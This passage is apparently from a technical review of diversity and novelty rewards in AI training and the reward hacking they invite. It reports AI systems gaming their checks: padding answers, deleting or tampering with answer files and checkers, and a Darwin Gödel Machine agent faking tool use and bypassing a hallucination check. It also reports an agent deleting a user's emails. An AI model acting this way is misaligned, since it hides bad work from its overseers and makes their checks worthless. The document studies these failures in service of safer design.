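For two answers with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². If c is 0.9, it is only 0.19, while for completely dissimilar answers it is 1. (In practice the program adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table first, so that near-identical answers don't produce an enormous negative logarithm.)

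Chen and colleagues preferred the determinant to the average distance between answers because a model can raise the average by producing two widely separated clusters. This happened in their test with cities. When they rewarded average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, though Budapest still accounted for 45.

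A worse problem appeared on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. At first the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse. In the published example, it calculated that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of 5.

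The exploit was possible because the answer check used only the final answer, while the embedding covered the whole response. The model could therefore write anything after the answer without losing any reward. This failure differs somewhat from that of the fooling images because the answer was correct. The problem was that the designers also cared about the rest of the response, which the answer check didn't cover.

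Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model exploited that reward as well. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks added up to, it answered correctly, then invented and solved a second problem, about how long Bobby had to walk his dog. The new text was superficially related to the prompt, and the similarity check could measure only that. The paper gives one example of each exploit but doesn't report how often they occurred.

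The problem did not appear when a reward model, a network trained to score answers, rated the whole response. In that setting, DQO got 76.3 percent of the problems right on the first try, compared with 76.8 percent for training on quality alone. It found at least one correct answer in ten tries for 91.2 percent of the problems, compared with 87.9 percent, so the extra variety was useful to anyone who could check several answers.

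This defence works only if the reward model gives padded answers lower scores and the drop in score is larger than the gain in diversity. Putting more weight on diversity can make the gain larger than the drop. With α set to 2, reducing the number added to the diagonal from 1 to 0.1 lowered first-try accuracy from 76.7 to 63.5 percent. If the reward model had given padded answers higher scores, both rewards would have encouraged padding.

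### Paying only for variety in correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the simple answer check and restricted the diversity bonus instead. Their method, DIVER, works like this:

1. Sample eight answers to a maths problem. Give each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0.
2. Measure how different each answer is from the other seven, by its wording or by the share of its formulas that appear in none of the others. An answer with ten formulas, four of them unique, gets 0.4.
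3. Cap this number at 0.65 and multiply it by a weight, which starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training.
4. Add the result to the rewards of correct answers only.

A correct answer with a diversity of 0.9 therefore starts with 1 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 1.065, and one with a diversity of 0.3 gets 1.03. A wrong answer gets 0, however unusual it is.

Excluding wrong answers from the diversity bonus matters even though the bonus's weight, 0.065, is much less than 1. The training algorithm scores each answer relative to its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong and all can receive the bonus, their rewards differ only because of diversity, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into a full-sized training signal. On hard problems, the model would therefore learn to give unusual wrong answers.

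Hu and colleagues tested a diversity bonus applied to correct answers only, wrong answers only, or all answers. When wrong answers received the bonus, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell severely. A length penalty kept responses shorter, but accuracy was still poor. Only restricting the bonus to correct answers worked well. With both diversity measures combined, that version averaged 43.1 percent on six maths benchmarks, against 40.7 percent for a similar method without the bonus.

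The method without the bonus produced more varied answers by both of DIVER's measures. So the improvement didn't come from greater variety, and a high diversity score alone didn't indicate good reasoning.

The paper also presents a theorem that the diversity bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof treats the bonus as a sum of small changes in diversity while the model writes its answer, which is a standard way to add guidance without changing the goal. But these changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer, and the usual guarantee requires that total to be zero. A model that always gives the same correct answer is as good as any other under the original reward, but a varied set of correct answers earns more under the new one. If the bonus has a small weight, a correct answer still earns more than a wrong one, but this helps only on problems where the model can find a correct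 answer.

DIVER relies on the answer check being reliable, which is a reasonable assumption for problems with a known answer. But the check doesn't cover the rest of the response, so a correct answer followed by irrelevant text would pass and receive the bonus, as in GSM8K. When all eight answers are correct, diversity is again the only thing that separates them. The cap may help, because padding gains nothing once an answer has reached 0.65. Hu and colleagues tried different weights but did not compare runs with and without the cap, so its effect is unclear.

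### A threshold for quality

Open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, have no answer to check. For these, *Forty Shades of Blue* uses the quality threshold described earlier. Its method, MoDA (MOde-conditioned Diversity Alignment), sets the threshold from what the original model could already do:

1. Before training, sample five answers to each prompt from the original model and score them with the reward model.
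2. Set the threshold at the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the highest and the average. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + ½ × (6 − 4) = 3.
3. During training, generate six answers to the prompt, each with a different instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
4. Give each answer a quality reward that rises with its score but levels off.
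5. If the answer reaches the threshold, add a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five.
6. Subtract penalties for excessive length, for using the wrong language and for formatting faults such as mentioning the role.

Two clusters of similar answers earn little because the bonus depends on the nearest answer. When running the model, users include the role instructions if they want variety and leave them out if they want a single answer.

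The paper compares this with simpler rewards on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven standard benchmarks when the model has the role instructions. The last column shows how much the model's answers to open-ended prompts differ in meaning.

| Reward during training | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
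| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| MoDA | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Rewarding diversity alone nearly maximised the diversity measure and made the answers almost useless. Adding a quality reward did not prevent this when diversity had a weight of 10, because the model could make up for bad answers by making them different. The threshold prevents this, but adding the two rewards with a diversity weight of 1 also worked fairly well. The threshold's main advantage may be that designers don't have to find the right weight by trial and error.

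The benchmarks are useful evidence because they do not rely on the reward model used in training. But it isn't clear whether the simpler versions kept the penalties, so the benchmarks can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the penalties. At least the language penalty mattered, because without it some models mixed languages, which raised their diversity. GLM-4-9B needed a language penalty at least a hundred times stronger.

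A threshold requires less of the quality score than MAP-Elites does, because the score only has to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Even that is hard when training also rewards answers for being unusual.

### When the check itself is wrong

The reward model in *Forty Shades of Blue* was known to favour long answers, even to questions that needed short ones. GLM-4-9B learned to exploit this by opening its answers with needless preambles. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers with its own quality score, its quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the preambles raised the score only to about 3.3, so they explain less than half of the loss. The length penalty did not prevent this exploit because it applied the same limit to every prompt.

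MoDA also reduced answer quality when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The diversity of the model's answers on NoveltyBench tripled, but their quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39, while average accuracy on the seven standard benchmarks rose slightly. Meeting a threshold on one quality score therefore doesn't guarantee good quality on another, and the loss would not have shown up on the standard benchmarks.

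A quality threshold would not filter out larger errors in the score. If Nguyen and colleagues had given a diversity bonus to every image that the classifier labelled with more than 90 percent confidence, hundreds of unrecognisable images would have qualified. Raising the threshold to 99 percent would still have admitted many of them and would have excluded real photographs that the classifier was less sure about. Penalties would help only if somebody had already noticed what the fooling images had in common.

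The diversity bonus can make errors in the quality check more harmful. Suppose a reward model accepts three sound arguments for some claim and thirty fabricated ones. Without the bonus, a model that has found a sound argument can repeat it. With the bonus, if six roles compete to be different, at most three can use distinct sound arguments. The others must either repeat one and lose most of their bonus, or switch to a fabricated one. None of these papers tested this case, but it seems likely wherever convincing wrong answers outnumber right ones.

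Checking the final answer has the same weakness if the designers also care about the reasoning. DIVER gives its bonus to any response with the correct final answer, even if its argument is invalid, and an unusual invalid argument receives a larger bonus than a familiar valid one. Hu and colleagues assessed reasoning quality by having another language model rank the responses, and it ranked DIVER's first far more often than those of the other methods. This is somewhat reassuring because, unlike the model that judged stories and opinions during the search, this judge was not used in training, so DIVER could not have learned to exploit its errors.

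## Case reports and safety arguments about open-ended search

Researchers often discover exploits by accident and rarely publish them. Two collections try to make up for this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories, chosen from 90 that researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life sent in. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from the rest of machine learning, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved.

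Both groups picked stories because they were surprising, so the collections show what can happen but not how often. Most of the stories involve a fixed reward, but they are still relevant to novelty search, which might find the same exploits.

### Searches that followed a fixed score

GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software and scores each candidate repair by how many tests the repair passes. The tests for one faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the test, that program and all the others then got perfect scores.

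Google DeepMind's FunSearch also searches for programs that maximize a fixed score, but a language model writes the changes to the programs. The researchers tried it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed a symmetry in some of the high-scoring programs and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which led to the largest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also produced programs that tampered with their inputs or with the stored answer used to check them. The programs could do this because they had access to the checker. The cap set discovery was still genuine, since anyone can verify that a set of points is valid.

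Novelty search could also find the empty-list program, and designers who picked programs by the number of tests passed might choose it. The deleted files are more worrying because running one strange program corrupted the scores of all the others. Novelty search runs many strange candidates, so it needs a checker they can't access at least as much as any other search does.

As with the treasure-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge, wider exploration can uncover exploits that earlier agents missed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack, using a language model's assessment of progress as an extra reward. The agent passed the success check in 40 percent of attempts, an unprecedented rate, by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then sometimes looked like the Oracle, and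 the check accepted them. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that earlier methods missed this exploit because they explored less.

### Searches that rewarded variety

A smaller group of stories involves novelty or quality-diversity search directly. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they used MAP-Elites to collect many gaits in simulation. The quality score was speed, and the descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

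Sumeet Batra and colleagues saw something similar when they used a quality-diversity method on a simulated humanoid, with foot contact as the descriptor. They removed the rule that ends a run when the robot's body drops too low. The robot immediately fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

Lehman and colleagues list elbow walking as a valid solution that nobody had expected, whereas Dharna and colleagues list hip gliding among exploits of a badly constrained environment. The behaviours are nearly the same, but people wanted different things from them. A robot with damaged feet can use a gait that doesn't need them, but the humanoid benchmark is usually meant to teach walking. Neither a descriptor nor a speed score could have been used to determine which behaviour counted as cheating.

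The clearest example of a novelty reward failing is an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play *Pokémon Red*. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent quickly left its starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. The television in the maze causes the same problem, but in this case nobody had created the distraction on purpose. Whidden fixed the problem by raising the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new.

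In ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles, the exploit affected the descriptor, which is the set of skills a puzzle is labeled as requiring. ACES keeps an archive in the style of MAP-Elites, with a cell for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten programming skills. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills they require. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second model included those skills in its labels. Most of the cells filled up, largely with irrelevant code. The designers solved the problem by showing the second model only the code.

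Rainbow Teaming had trouble with its quality score instead. It uses MAP-Elites to collect varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, to help developers find weaknesses. The score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response was unsafe. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, the archive filled with prompts for which the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe. As with the fooling images, searching for variety produced a varied collection of the classifier's errors. A judge that compared responses with one another was harder to exploit.

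### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply the idea of an archive to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests each change on programming problems:

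1. Start the archive with one agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model itself never changes.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high benchmark scores and few working offspring have a better chance, but no agent's chance is zero.
3. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts, propose an improvement and build it into a new version of its code.
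4. Test the new agent. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The system isn't doing novelty search, because it has no descriptor and uses the score to help decide which agents reproduce. But it keeps low-scoring agents as stepping stones, and they were useful. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python programs, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A version that kept only its latest working agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

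Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents on a benchmark that the search had not used. Polyglot contains problems in several programming languages.

| Benchmark used in the search | Benchmark used in the test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

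The agent from the SWE-bench search did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot search, which is good evidence that it had not merely learned tricks for one benchmark. The Polyglot agent transferred much less well to SWE-bench. Both benchmarks also grade programs by running tests, so the comparison would not reveal a general habit of writing poor code that passes tests.

In a separate experiment, an agent gamed its evaluation. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, sometimes wrote text that imitated using a tool, including invented test results, without actually using it. Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this behavior. One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the measure, while another scored the full 2.0 by bypassing the check without solving the problem, even though the researchers had hidden the checking code while the agents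 modified themselves. Gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code.

Anyone who chose the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the wrong one. The archive still contained the other agent, but high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, so an exploit can spread to later generations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment in this way if the benchmark omits something important.

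Later systems may not avoid the problem. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers whole lineages of agents. This should help the search keep stepping stones, because an agent with a low score can have excellent descendants. It would not help if those descendants scored well because they inherited an exploit.

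### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) considers open-ended search in general, meaning search intended to keep producing new things. It distinguishes between what the designers want, what the search selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the first two are usually close. For example, designers who want an accurate classifier reward it for accuracy. In open-ended search, the designers set up conditions that they hope will eventually lead to something useful, and a longer chain of events is harder to steer.

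The main example is biological evolution, which produced human intelligence by selecting for survival and reproduction, without any explicit criterion for intelligence. It also gave humans desires that no longer serve survival and reproduction well. Hunger helped people's ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Designers who relied on a similar process would have little control over the goals their agents developed.

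Tighter control can also slow progress and prevent useful discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one in which a central agency assigns the work and restricts what they share. The first would probably make more progress but might also publish better ways to make weapons. Dharna and colleagues describe a program by Mario Krenn that assembled virtual optics experiments and added useful arrangements to its own toolbox. Krenn believed that the equipment he had allowed could produce at most nine-dimensional entanglement, a kind of quantum link between particles. The program found an arrangement that produced ten-dimensional entanglement, which led to new physics. It would have missed this arrangement if Krenn had built his assumption into it as a limit.

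Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations, and their evidence is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest. The researchers therefore propose experiments. In one, they would run a search for a while, make several copies of its state, and continue each copy with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. In another, novelty search would have to find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This would be hard, because novelty search normally has to run a behaviour to determine what it does.

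### Whether novelty makes a system unpredictable

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a stronger claim, that unpredictability is part of what open-endedness means. They take their definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which itself treats solving the safety problems as a minimum specification for an open-ended system. Let L(t, s) be the expected error of an observer who has watched the system up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at time s. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

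- It is novel. For any t < s there is a later time u with L(t, u) > L(t, s), so there is always something still to come that is harder to predict.
- It is learnable. For t < s < u, L(s, u) < L(t, u), so watching for longer improves the prediction.

Suppose an observer who stops watching in January predicts March with an error of 2 and December with an error of 3, while one who watches until June predicts December with an error of 2.5. These numbers fit both conditions. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety check in January can't guarantee what the system does in December. They add that the system's values may drift as it changes, and that it may be difficult to trace how a particular behaviour arose.

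The conclusion about safety checks is sound, but it applies to fewer systems than it might seem. Novelty search in a walled maze isn't open-ended by this definition, because it eventually runs out of places to reach. A system can also be hard to predict without being harmful. The second condition is somewhat reassuring, since people who keep watching can keep improving their predictions.

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least lets designers predict that high-reward behaviour is more likely. The cases make this contrast look weaker. For example, GenProg's designers could predict that it would find programs that passed the tests, but not that one of them would return an empty list. The paper also describes an agent that deleted a user's emails after its software had discarded an earlier instruction to ask first.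 The agent was pursuing an assigned task, so this is evidence about long-running agents in general more than about search for novelty.

### The case for giving up the objective

Stanley and Lehman made the opposite case in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Dharna and colleagues summarise the book as arguing that objectives are inherently deceptive and misaligned for sufficiently hard tasks. They take this as a reason to doubt that better proxies alone will solve reward hacking.

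The strongest form of the argument is about selection pressure. When a search selects agents by score, an agent that exploits the score has more offspring, some of them exploit it even better, and these soon take over the population. Novelty search rewards an exploit only while it is new, so it does not keep selecting for better versions, and other kinds of agent survive too.

Lehman and colleagues report a result that fits this argument. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to zero, because most mutations are harmful in the short term. This prevented the population from adapting later. The problem went away when the search did not have to focus on short-term fitness gains.

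Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that it may be desirable for agents to outgrow whatever the search selected for. Much of AI safety is concerned with a powerful agent strongly tied to a slightly wrong objective. Humans are not tied to evolution's objective in this way, and many things they value, such as justice and creativity, would disappear if they cared only about reproduction. The argument depends on agents changing in a direction that people would like, and human history is a single example, judged by the humans it produced.

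The cases fit the argument about selection pressure better, but only partly. Elbow walking filled one cell and did not displace the other gaits. But the Pokémon agent exploited its novelty reward, and in ACES the exploit affected the labels that determined which puzzles counted as different. Rainbow Teaming kept a quality score within each cell, so the pressure to exploit that score remained. Giving up the task reward shifts the pressure from that reward to whatever then determines which candidates survive. This is an improvement if the new measure is hard to exploit, as final position in a maze is.

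In one case with no explicit score, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that compete to copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved not to copy when given the test's inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards.

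The organisms evolved by natural selection rather than novelty search, and they gained from copying faster, which a pure novelty score would not reward. But Ofria's test was a condition for survival, like the minimal criteria in some versions of novelty search. A population can evolve to pass such a condition without fulfilling the condition's purpose, whether or not the search has an objective.

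### Looking through the archive

An archive gives people many agents to inspect instead of one. Cully and colleagues found the elbow walker because it was in a cell they had expected to be empty. If they had kept only the fastest robot, they might never have seen it. The descriptor separated this gait from the others, so they knew where to look.

Many exploits can be found without an archive because they get the highest scores. Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, scoring them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw tall poles that tipped over and swung their feet into the air. Looking at the best candidate was enough to reveal the exploit. An archive is more useful for finding exploits that don't yet have the highest score, or for finding a good alternative to one that does, like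 the agent that scored 1.67.

How much inspection this takes depends on how common the exploit is. If a tenth of the cells in a large archive contain one, checking 22 random cells gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one cell in an archive of 1,000 contains it, reaching the same chance means checking 900. Random checks would therefore have exposed the problems in ACES and Rainbow Teaming quickly, but the elbow walker might have gone unnoticed without the suspicious cell. Counting filled cells would have been misleading in ACES, because the false labels made the archive look more varied than it was.

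The inspector can also be mistaken. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of video clips. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. If an archive's descriptor came from the same camera view, real and apparent grasps could easily share a cell, and looking at more cells from that angle would not help the inspector tell them apart.

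Inspection becomes less reliable if its results determine which agents reproduce, because agents that happen to look acceptable then have more offspring. Ofria eventually solved his problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment instead of using a separate test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can support similar checks because it records every agent's parent and changes. If reviewers find an exploit in one agent, they can trace when it appeared and which descendants may have inherited it.

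Such a record is trustworthy only if the agents can't alter it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they can't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems whose modification procedure is also editable. Designers who allow this would need to keep the archive and the checks where the agents can't write to them.
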